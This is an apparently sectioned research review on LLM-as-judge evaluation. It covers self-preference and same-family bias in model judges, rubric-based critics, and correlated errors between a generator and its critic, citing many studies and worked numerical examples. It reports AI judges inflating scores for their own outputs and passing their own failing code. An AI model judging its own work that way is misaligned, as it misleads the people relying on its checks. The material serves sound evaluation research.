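Nobody knows which errors belong to the 40. If M misses an error under both lists, it may be unable to detect that error, or it may only need a better rule. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the second situation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged reports on the security of made-up cloud systems. When asked only for an overall verdict, it passed every report that had left out a planted problem. With hand-written lists of two, four and six checks, it caught 52%, 74% and 100% of all the flawed reports, while the share of correct reports it passed stayed at 96%. Sonnet could detect the omissions, but the original instructions didn't include checking for them.

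The results of Alharbi are less encouraging. The experiment inserted 145 errors into 55 of the papers, and the two reviewing models found 12.1% of them with an ordinary prompt. Adding an instruction to cross-check figures and claims raised this to 22.2%, a large improvement from a small change, but the models still missed 78% of the errors. The two models also missed different errors. With the ordinary prompt and only the text to read, Qwen found 1% of the cases in which a number contradicted the paper's own results, and Pixtral found 36%. Neither model noticed any reversed trends.

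A study of checking rules that used only Qwen could therefore reach a very different conclusion about numerical checks than one that used only Pixtral. Pixtral's lead needs some caution, because Pixtral was also used to propose the errors and to classify which reviews had found them (a human check confirmed 92% of a sample of those classifications). Alharbi also breaks down the results by type of error only for the ordinary prompt, so the cross-checking instruction may have helped Qwen with numbers.

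Counting only the errors a rule list catches is risky too, because a critic that rejects everything catches them all. In the security experiment, a list of twelve checks written by Claude Opus caught every flawed report but passed only 4% of the correct ones. Most of the checks that failed correct reports required something that wasn't part of the task, such as advice on fixing the problem. The handbook team should plant errors in some answers, leave others unchanged, and report the results for both groups.

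In that experiment the choice of critic made little difference. With Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus as the critic, the hand-written list passed 96% to 100% of correct reports and the generated list passed 0% to 4%. Any of the three would have ranked the two lists correctly. But all three come from one model family, so their agreement doesn't show what a critic from another company would do.

### One cell of a larger table

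Bias has been a single quantity so far, but one part of it cancels much more reliably than the rest. Imagine a table with a row for each judge j and a column for each candidate c, meaning each source of answers. The usual way to break down the score in a cell is:

```
P(j,c) = mean + judge effect(j) + candidate effect(c) + interaction(j,c)
```

The judge effect is how generously judge j scores everyone. The candidate effect is how well c's answers score across judges in general, which is the table's closest measure of quality. The interaction is the part of the score specific to j judging c, like the extra point the piano teacher gives her own pupils.

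If M judges only its own answers, the team has one cell of this table. Suppose the score is 78. Here are three of the many ways to produce it, again with invented numbers:

| Explanation | Mean | Judge effect | Candidate effect | Interaction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M writes good answers | 70 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 78 |
| M is a lenient judge | 70 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 78 |
| M favours its own answers | 70 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 78 |

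More questions would pin down the 78 more exactly and bring the team no closer to choosing between the rows.

Comparing prompts A and B adds a second cell in the same row, because M's answers under each prompt count as separate candidates. Subtracting one cell from the other removes the mean and the judge effect. *CyclicJudge* (2026) relies on the same fact when it has every judge in a panel score every output. The difference still includes the change in the candidate effect, which the team wants, and any change in the interaction, which it doesn't. The isolation argument is therefore half right, since a fixed critic removes general leniency but not leniency towards a particular kind of answer. According to *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), only adding judges, not test items, reduces the error from such interactions.

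The breakdown assumes that a point means the same thing to every judge, which isn't always true. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, the GPT judge Terra ranked its own answer above 93.7% of its competitors, even though its bias towards that answer was negative (−0.75 rubric points). A strict judge can give its own answer a low score and other answers even lower ones, so the study's main analysis used ranks.

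A judge can also be better at telling right answers from wrong ones for some models than for others. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On biology questions, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.53 on answers from a Qwen model but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3, an older member of its own family. Mistral Large, which is unrelated to either, showed a similar gap, scoring 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from Gemma 3's answers being hard to judge, rather than from Gemma 4 missing the mistakes of a related model. In the same case study, a statistical correction that assumed equal accuracy on both models' answers gave a confident but wrong result about which model was better.

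### Four families judging one another

Awuni and colleagues completed a table of this kind for the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. As discussed earlier, their study shows how answer quality can be mistaken for favouritism, and the algebra explains why. They compared answers to 194 prompts across all six pairings of the families, in both orders, with a judge from each family, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgements.

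Each comparison shares out one point between two answers, so every judge gives an average of half a point and the judge effect is zero by design. The obvious measure of favouritism, support for the judge's own family minus average support for the others, reads along a judge's row. The candidate effects add up to zero, which means that the other three average minus one third of the family's own effect. The same is true of the interactions in a row. Reading along the row therefore gives:

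```
row-wise measure    = 4/3 × (candidate effect + interaction)
column-wise measure = 4/3 × interaction
```

The column-wise measure is the corrected comparison, which keeps the answers fixed and changes the judge, so the candidate effect drops out. The results, in percentage points, were:

| Family | Support from own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Column-wise lift | Row-wise measure |
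|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 | about 5.7 |
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 | about 5.7 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 | −0.4 |

The row-wise measure correlated at 0.95 with the families' strength, estimated from wins and losses as chess ratings are. It also made Llama and Gemma look equally biased, although Gemma's lift is more than twice as large. (The row-wise figures for these two families follow from the other published numbers.) With the column-wise measure, the correlation with strength fell to −0.24, and all four families showed a lift that chance would be unlikely to produce. The average lift was 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4).

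A judge's high scores for its own work can reflect the quality of that work rather than bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between the scores it gave its own work and the scores it gave others' work, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's work highly. The study found no significant self-preference after controlling for quality and excluding two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad.

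The same-family effect in the four-family study could reflect good judgement, since a Qwen judge might recognise real merits in Qwen answers that other judges overlook. To test this, Awuni and colleagues had people compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing where the answers came from. The researchers excluded one of the three annotators for careless labelling, under criteria set in advance, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs. If the favoured answers had been better, adding the human verdicts to the statistical model should have reduced the same-family effect, but it rose from 0.370 to 0.382. This is useful evidence against the good-judgement explanation, but the two annotators disagreed on a third of the pairs, so they could easily have missed small differences in quality.

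Familiarity is a more promising explanation. A language model assigns a probability to each token it reads, and answers from a judge's own family were about twice as predictable to it, per token, as answers from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added this predictability to the statistical model, the same-family effect fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. They do not claim that familiarity causes 61% of the bias. Coefficients in this kind of model can shift for technical reasons when a variable is added, and some third property could make a text both predictable and good. The measure also covered only the first 400 characters of each answer. An experiment that changed the predictability of answers without changing their quality would give stronger evidence.

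The order of the answers influenced the verdict even more than model family did. When the two answers swapped places, the judge picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases. The Gemma judge did so in 78.8% of cases, mostly because it chose whichever answer came first. Random inconsistency can't explain a rate that high. If a judge independently picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, it contradicts itself with probability 2p(1−p), which is at most 50%.

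The design cancels a judge's bias toward the first answer, because each answer comes first once and a judge that always picks the first gives each side one win. But pairs whose winner changes with the order count as ties, which also removes any family preference in them. The lift was 21.1 points among pairs with a consistent winner, but these are a selected group in which steadier judges count for more, so 21.1 is not a better estimate than 6.7.

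The direction of the result is solid for these models. The lift was positive in all 72 variants of the analysis, ranging from 3.9 to 23.1 points, and a repeat with the smaller judges at higher numerical precision gave 6.6 points. The result may not generalize further, because the four model families are old by now and the prompts were open-ended and in English. The study measures only same-family favouritism, so the figure for identical weights could well be different.

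It also doesn't show whether the lift changes with the generator's prompt, which matters most to the handbook team, because that prompt never varied. The lift seems large enough for such a change to matter. If M favoured its own answers by 6.7 points under prompt A and by 8.7 under prompt B, that alone would produce the two-point gain in the first example. It's hard to guess which way the lift would change. Prompt B fills the answers with handbook text that M didn't write, which might make them less familiar to M as a critic. But if the critic's prompt also includes the handbook, the quotations would be the most predictable part of the answers.

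## Self-preference: favouring one's own output, and being right to

To separate self-preference from good judgement, one needs an outside measure of quality and a way to remove the judge's general leniency. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, do this with a regression, a formula fitted to many scores at once. Slightly simplified, it is:

```
judge's score = leniency(j) + b(j) × quality + own(j) + family(j) + error
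```

Quality is the score that human raters gave the same output. Leniency is the judge effect from the earlier breakdown of scores, and b(j) is how closely judge j's scores follow quality. own(j) applies only when j wrote the output, and family(j) only when another model from j's family did. Self-preference is own(j), the extra credit a judge gives its own output over an equally good output from an unrelated model. If b(j) is 0.8, own(j) is 0.25 and the judge is otherwise neutral, it gives 0.40 to another model's answer of quality 0.5 and 0.65 to its own equally good answer.

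Self-preference bias can also be negative. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) define it as favouring or disfavouring one's own output, and some judges do underrate their own.

### What a win rate can hide

The simplest measure is the own-answer win rate, which is how often a judge picks its own answer over a rival's. Suppose model M compares its answers to 100 questions with model N's and picks its own 70 times. Here are three invented ways to get that result:

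| M's answer is better on | M picks its own when it is better | M picks its own when it is worse | Own-answer win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 questions | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 70% |
| 70 questions | 56 of 70 | 14 of 30 | 70% |
| 40 questions | 40 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 70% |

In the top row M judges perfectly. In the middle row it makes 28 mistakes, which cancel out. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, express the gap between the win rate and the true rate as the wins the judge gives itself but didn't earn, minus the wins it earned but didn't give itself. That gives 0 − 0, 14 − 14 and 30 − 0 for the three rows. Even the bottom row doesn't establish self-preference, because M might pick the worse answer half the time whoever wrote it.

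A model's win rate for its own answers is more useful when the other model judges the same pairs. If M picks its own answer in 70 of 100 pairs and N agrees with every choice, N picks its own answer in 30, and the two win rates add up to 100%. If N picks its own answer in 55, the rates add up to 125%, so the models must have disagreed on at least 25 pairs, each choosing its own answer. This test doesn't require an answer key, but it can't show which judge is at fault.

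In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to 620 clinical questions. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of its competitors' answers, while Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own above 18.8%. Most of this difference was due to quality, since the other seven judges also ranked Opus's answers near the top and Qwen's near the bottom. Both models still favoured themselves. Opus gave its own answers an average rank of 1.04, compared with about 2.0 from the other judges, and Qwen gave its own 6.7, compared with about 7.0. Across all eight judges, the average win rate for a model's own answers was 65%, whereas full agreement would give exactly 50%.

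### Recognition, familiarity and repeated mistakes

Researchers have proposed several causes of self-preference. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng studied models that judged news summaries and found that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more it favoured that text. The same year, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed familiarity instead. They found that model judges rated text higher than people did when the judges assigned it a high probability, whoever had written it. A model tends to assign its own text a high probability, so it could favour that text without recognising it. Familiarity also accounted statistically for much of the same-family effect that Awuni and colleagues measured.

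A judge can also repeat a mistake it made as a generator. Suppose M misreads "working days" in the company handbook as including Saturdays. It will miscount a deadline when it answers a customer and accept the miscount when it checks the answer. It would accept the same miscount from N, so this is a shared error more than favouritism. But N is less likely to make this mistake, so M will probably accept more of its own wrong answers than of N's.

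These causes need different remedies. Rewording an answer might make it less familiar to M and keep M from recognising it as its own, but M would still count Saturday as a working day.

### Tasks with known answers

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated bias from merit by using questions with an answer key. Eleven judges from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of seven fixed opponents. The tasks were 500 mathematics problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions and a set of programming exercises. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the main measures used only pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

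The largest Qwen model was seldom wrong on mathematics, so when it chose its own answer, that answer was the right one 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models favour themselves mostly for good reason. The 97% is weaker support for this than it looks, because a judge that always picked its own answer without reading either one would also score highly if it was good at mathematics. A similar problem weakens their finding that better generators are more accurate judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90. They measured accuracy on pairs that included the judge's own answer, so a judge that always chose its own answer would look more accurate the better it was at the task.

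The 86% figure avoids this problem but rests on few cases. It is an average over seven opponents, and the rate was 100% for five of them. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test, they had only 20 wrong answers from this model. They measured the probability of a vote instead of the final verdict and got 54%.

Reasoning before the verdict reduced the problem in the original experiment. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-32B chose its own wrong answer 71% of the time when it gave its verdict immediately and 56% when it reasoned first. A version trained for long reasoning did so 35% of the time, but it also wrote its own set of answers, so the amount of reasoning was not the only difference.

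### Human scores as the measure of quality

Many outputs, such as summaries and advice, have no answer key, so Spiliopoulou and colleagues used human ratings. Nine models each answered 596 prompts, producing 5,364 outputs. Three trained raters scored each output on six qualities, including completeness and faithfulness to the source. The same nine models then acted as judges.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own outputs higher than the human scores would predict. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B clearly underrated its own outputs. It underrated itself especially on faithfulness, where human raters saw little difference between the models. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest that the Llama models may judge their own outputs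 too harshly in this respect, but they don't know why.

The effects were small in absolute terms, but the judges' average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0. A bias of about 0.02 was as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it could reverse their order.

The method depends on accurate human scores. All three raters agreed 81% of the time, but most outputs received high marks, so much of that agreement could occur by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a judge notices real merits that the raters missed, the regression counts its higher scores as bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues checked for this by replacing the human scores with those of judges from other families. The pattern stayed much the same, and it also held when they controlled for length.

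### Would the judge accept another model's wrong answer?

Roytburg and colleagues raised the most serious challenge to the earlier results. Models tend to fail on hard questions, whose answers are also hard to judge, so a judge that picks its own wrong answer may just be guessing rather than favouring its own output.

To test this, they took questions on which a judge had given the worse answer and recorded the probability that it voted for that answer over a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had lost to the same better one, and recorded the probability again. The difference between the two probabilities is the part of the judge's preference that depends on authorship. They applied this control to four published methods, covering nine datasets and 16 models.

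On average, 89.6% of the measured effect disappeared, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Some examples:

| Judge and task | Probability of voting for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple-choice questions | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, multiple-choice questions | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple-choice questions | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
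| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

A judge that tossed a coin would score 50% in the middle column and zero in the last, so the middle column is a poor measure of self-preference, as is the 86% from Chen and colleagues. The last row is especially hard to reconcile with the recognition theory, because it comes from a repeat of the summary experiments by Panickssery and colleagues. With the control in place, GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own weaker summaries than for those of other models.

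The remaining tenth of the effect varied by task. Seven of the eleven judges still favoured themselves by a statistically significant amount on the multiple-choice questions, but only two did on mathematics. On the multiple-choice questions, the excess for the Qwen models rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points to 19.3.

The control can overstate or understate self-preference. If a strong model's mistakes are subtler than those of the models that replace it, even a fair judge will miss them more often, and the excess will look like self-preference. The matching rule also allows replacements from the judge's own family. If a Qwen judge favours other Qwen models too, the control would subtract some of that family preference as if it were guesswork.

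Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and reported consistent but less precise results. This helps test the repeated-mistake explanation. If M favoured its own miscounted deadlines only because it believed the count, it should favour N's identical miscounts just as much.

The critique's subtraction points to poor judgement rather than bias, but this is little help to a team that wants to catch errors, because wrong answers still get through. Llama 3.1 8B showed almost no favouritism on the multiple-choice questions, yet it gave its own wrong answers a 35.5% chance of winning.

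### What survives the critique

The critique applies to studies that only count how often a judge accepts its own bad work. It is much weaker against studies that compare this with how often the judge accepts other models' bad work, or how often other judges accept the same answers.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) made the first kind of comparison. Its judges ruled yes or no on individual requirements, which leaves less room for taste than choosing the better of two answers. In the programming part, a judge decided whether a program would pass a particular test, and running the program gave the correct verdict. For each of twelve judges, the researchers took the rate at which it wrongly passed its own programs that failed the test, and divided it by the average rate at which it wrongly passed failing programs from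 unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

| Judge | Own failed tests it passed | Unrelated models' failed tests it passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate of the twelve judges, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It was excellent at spotting other models' failures but far worse at spotting its own.

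The figure of 20 probably overstates the effect, because stronger models' failures were harder to judge than weaker models' failures. But difficulty doesn't explain all of it. When Pombal and colleagues used only tests that both GPT-5 and one similarly capable model had failed, the ratio was still 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. The exact size is less certain than the published intervals suggest, because they were calculated as if each test were independent. GPT-5's 337 failed tests came from at most 177 programs, and a single bug can fail many tests.

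It's also unclear whether this is favouritism. A model that misreads a programming problem will write the wrong program and may then use the same misreading to predict that the program passes. Requiring both models to fail a test doesn't rule this out, since they may fail it for different reasons. Either explanation is a problem for a same-model setup.

The bias was much weaker for simple instructions such as "no commas". Nearly every judge's ratio was above 1, but only two were clearly above it. GPT-5's ratio of 1.5 was based on only 32 failures and could easily be due to chance.

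*The Judge Is Not Impartial* held each answer fixed and changed the judge. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher in a list of eight than the other seven judges did. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 0.32 to 2.94 places. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest effect, ranking its own answers at about 1.7 on average when the others ranked them at about 4.7. Strong models have less room to show the effect because other judges already rank their answers near the top. Opus 5 raised its own answers by 0.97 places, when the most it could have raised them was about one.

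Random errors on hard questions can't easily explain this result, because they would move a judge's own answer down as well as up. A difference in standards could explain it. If Sol gives some quality more weight than other models do, and also writes answers that have it, Sol will rank its own answers highly without favouring them because they are its own. A simple preference for length seems an unlikely explanation, since judges showed less self-preference when their answers were longer than usual. The physician review could help settle whether Sol's standards are better or worse than the panel's, but it was still incomplete when the study appeared. In the four-family study by Awuni and colleagues, human verdicts did not indicate that the favoured answers were better.

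These two studies also used much newer models than the critique, which mostly tested Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, and nothing more recent than Llama 4 Scout. The critique's 89.6% figure therefore doesn't justify dismissing their results.

### Evidence on the causes

Hiding the models' names does little to prevent self-preference. The 1.22-position effect in the medical study appeared with all names hidden. In a subset of 200 questions, showing the names reduced the effect from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. With names hidden, the judges might still have recognised their own style.

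Pombal and colleagues tested recognition more directly by asking nine judges whether each output was their own. On the programming tests, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for outputs that a judge recognised as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. The gap was smaller on medical conversations (1.01 and 0.78) and smaller still on simple instructions. These results support a link between recognition and self-preference but don't establish that one causes the other, because the programs most typical of a model's style may also contain its most typical mistakes.

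Familiarity explained less of the self-preference than one might expect. Pombal and colleagues grouped outputs by how predictable they were to each judge, then compared the judge's own outputs with others in the most predictable quarter. If familiarity were the only cause, the ratio should have been about 1. It was 1.48 on the programming tests and 1.03 on medical conversations. Grouping by quarters is fairly crude, though, and a judge's own outputs may still have been more predictable than the others within that quarter.

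More reasoning doesn't seem to reliably reduce self-preference either. After controlling for guesswork, Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning had inconsistent effects and increased self-preference in several Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues found that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned at high effort, its accuracy on simple instructions rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.63. The ratio may have risen because reasoning removed more of the judge's errors on other models' work than on its own, rather than because the judge passed more of its own failures.

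Yang and colleagues compared self-preference in 20 models, using pairs of answers that two other models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The more capable models were often no less biased than the others, and sometimes more biased. Having the models judge each quality of an answer separately reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

### Judges that are harder on themselves

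Some other judges, like Llama 3 8B, are harsher on their own output. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues found that three models were less likely to pass their own failures than those of unrelated models, with ratios of 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick, 0.80 for Llama 4 Scout and 0.90 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Haiku's ratio rose to 1.13 when it was compared with models of similar quality, while the ratios of the two Llama models stayed well below 1. Scout looked harsh on itself by this ratio, but the ratio counts only failures that a judge wrongly passes, and a judge also affects scores by wrongly rejecting good work. In total scores, after adjusting for general leniency, Scout gave itself about 2.6 points more out of 100 than the reference did, and GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points more. The reference was a majority vote of five models, so these figures measure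 disagreement with a panel of models rather than with a doctor.

General strictness can look like self-criticism too. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), five models explained the risks of different types of merchant, then scored one another's explanations and their own out of ten. GPT-5.1 scored its own work 0.33 points below the average from the other judges, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.31 below. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored theirs 0.77 and 0.71 above. The researchers describe GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet as having negative self-evaluation bias, but a judge that is strict with everyone would also score itself below the other judges' average.

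A strict judge can still favour its own output, as GPT-5.6 Terra did in the medical study. Wang and colleagues' 26 payment experts generally gave lower scores than the models did, and their scores were closest to those of GPT-5.1 and Claude. This suggests that those two models were the better calibrated judges, whether or not they favoured their own output.

Averaging over judges can hide these differences. When Pombal and colleagues fitted a single statistical model to the HealthBench verdicts of all twelve judges, the overall effect of judging one's own output was indistinguishable from zero, partly because some judges favoured themselves and others marked themselves down. Models from the same family can also differ in direction. After controlling for guesswork, Llama 3.2 3B marked itself down on the multiple-choice questions, while Llama 3.3 70B favoured itself.

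## Shared errors between generator and critic, within and across model families

A critic with no self-preference, or one that scores its own work harshly, will still pass an error it would have made itself. For example, adjusting M's scores for favouritism wouldn't stop M from accepting deadlines that count Saturdays as working days, because it would accept them from any author.

A team that wants to stop wrong answers needs to know how often its generator and critic make errors on the same questions. Picking a critic from another model family, as is usually advised, can help, but the critic's accuracy often matters more.

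### The joint error rate

Call the generator's error rate p1. The critic's error rate, p2, is the share of answers on which its verdict is wrong, either because it passes a wrong answer or because it rejects a right one. When both go wrong on the same question, a wrong answer gets past the critic. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate at which two models err together as:

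```
joint error rate = p1 × p2  +  r × √(p1(1 − p1)) × √(p2(1 − p2))
```

The first term, p1 × p2, is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The second is the extra overlap from r, the correlation between the errors. When r = 0, knowing that the generator is wrong doesn't help predict whether the critic is wrong, and when r = 1, they are wrong on exactly the same questions. The formula rearranges the definition of correlation, in which r is the joint error rate minus p1 × p2, divided by the product of the two square roots, which are the standard deviations of the errors.

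The error rates also limit how large or small the overlap can be:

```
max(0, p1 + p2 − 1)  ≤  joint error rate  ≤  the smaller of p1 and p2
```

The upper limit holds because two models can't share more errors than the more accurate one makes. The lower limit is above zero only when the two error rates add up to more than 100%, which can happen on false claims when models answer yes too readily. If two models each accept 60% of false claims, they must both accept at least 20% of them. When Gorbett and colleagues asked models directly whether claims were true, more than half of the pairings they tested had a lower limit above zero for this reason.

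Suppose the generator answers 20 of 100 handbook questions wrongly. The formula gives the following results for six possible critics:

| Critic's error rate | Correlation r | Wrong answers passed | Wrong answers stopped | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| 20% | 1 | 20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 6.3 | 13.7 | 3.7 |
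| 30% | 0.26 | 10.8 | 9.2 | 19.2 |

Gorbett and colleagues measured an average error correlation of 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. If the critics are equally accurate, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 stops 1.6 more wrong answers per hundred answers checked. It also rejects 1.6 more right answers, because the critic makes the same number of mistakes but more of them fall on right answers.

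Halving the critic's error rate does better on both counts. At a correlation of 0.36, the more accurate critic passes 6.3 wrong answers instead of 9.8 and rejects 3.7 right ones instead of 10.2. To pass as few wrong answers through diversity alone, a critic with a 20% error rate would need a correlation of about 0.15. The bottom row shows the risk of picking a critic only because it is different. That critic is less correlated with the generator but also less accurate, so it passes more wrong answers than the critic in the third row and rejects nearly twice as many right ones.

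The comparison assumes that the correlation stays at 0.36 as the critic improves. It may not, but the better critic would lose its advantage only if the correlation rose to about 0.65, nearly the highest value possible with error rates of 20% and 10%. A less accurate critic can still pass fewer wrong answers if its errors overlap little enough with the generator's. A critic with a 20% error rate and fully independent errors would pass only 4.0 wrong answers, although it would reject 16 right ones.

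### Why one model in two roles doesn't always repeat its mistakes

A generator and critic with identical weights can still make different errors, so r can be below 1 and the critic can be useful. Suppose M always answers 10 of 100 questions wrongly, gets another 20 wrong half the time, and always answers the other 70 correctly. It makes 20 errors on average. If M answers all the questions again in a fresh session, it will be wrong both times on the first 10 and on about 5 of the next 20. The joint error rate is then 15%, and r is (0.15 − 0.04) / 0.16, or about 0.69. A second attempt can expose the occasional mistakes, but not the 10 that M makes every time.

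Models repeat some errors almost every time. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) asked GPT-4o nine multiple-choice questions 1,200 times each, randomizing the order of the options and leaving out the passages the questions were about. On three of the nine, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. Using a fresh session of the same model as the critic would give almost no protection against errors like these.

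But even a near-certain wrong answer can depend on the surrounding text. Bradley also removed the questions and asked the model to choose from the options alone. It chose the same answer as before for one of the three questions and a different answer for another. Removing the question is a much bigger change than replacing a drafting prompt with a critic's prompt, so this doesn't show how often a critic's prompt would change the answer.

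The critic's task also differs from the generator's, because the critic reads a finished answer. Seeing that answer may make a slip easy to spot, or it may make a wrong answer seem more plausible. A model's errors as generator and critic could therefore be less or more correlated than its errors on two attempts at the same question, and only experiments with critics checking real outputs can settle which.

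A critic can repeat the generator's error even when it is given the correct answer. In *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*, Hassell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built agents that learn from written critiques of their earlier answers, using the same model as agent and critic. The critic received the agent's attempt and the correct answer, but in early versions it sometimes stuck to the model's original misunderstanding when explaining what had gone wrong. The researchers then required the critic to restate the correct answer and judge the attempt before explaining anything, and they report that this significantly reduced the problem.

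This observation comes from the design stage, with no count of how often it happened. The critic always ran on the agent's model, so the observation doesn't show whether another model would have accepted the correction more easily. It is still a useful warning for the handbook team. Giving M the handbook when it acts as critic may not correct its misreading of "working days", because M may read the relevant passage the same way again.

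### Independently written programs

Software engineers encountered shared errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. The theory assumes that the programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for deciding from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million more. All of them were correct on more than 99% of these, and six never failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together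 on about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so studying at different universities did not prevent them. In one case, more than one student overlooked one of the two ways in which the angle between three points can show that they lie on a straight line.

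Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, and they warned that their result might not extend to other programs. Some proponents of the method criticised the work anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating it.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI models as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used 23 models in five coding systems, such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, and had each model write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million further tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical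 mistake: they used the circle that passes through three points, but the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

Most of the coding systems ran models from only one developer, so pairs from different systems are a rough stand-in for cross-family pairs. Among programs that failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same system failed on exactly the same tests, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems. The share of pairs with no positive correlation between their failures was 12% within systems and 32% across them. Pairing different systems therefore seems to have added some diversity, although Ron and colleagues describe the two patterns as similar and identical failures remained common.

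The experiment also shows that diversity can help. Taking a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests. More than half of the original average came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and the other two programs in a group could outvote it. But when two of the three made the same mistake about circles, the vote preserved it, and the worst groups still failed 419 tests. A second model can likewise catch mistakes that only the first model makes, but not those that both make.

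### Two models judging the same claims

Gorbett and colleagues tested directly whether models from different families share fewer errors. They used 15 models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Each model judged the same true and false claims from five datasets, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia." For each pair of models, the researchers counted how many false claims both accepted.

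The family comparison uses probes rather than the models' written verdicts. Probes are simple classifiers, which the researchers trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether it had just read a true or a false claim. They tried mass-mean probes, which compare the activity with the averages for true and false claims, and logistic probes, which fit a standard statistical classifier to the same data.

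| Measure | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False claims both accepted, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False claims both accepted, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Cross-family pairs had less correlated errors with both types of probe, but their joint error rate fell by less than a point with one type and rose slightly with the other.

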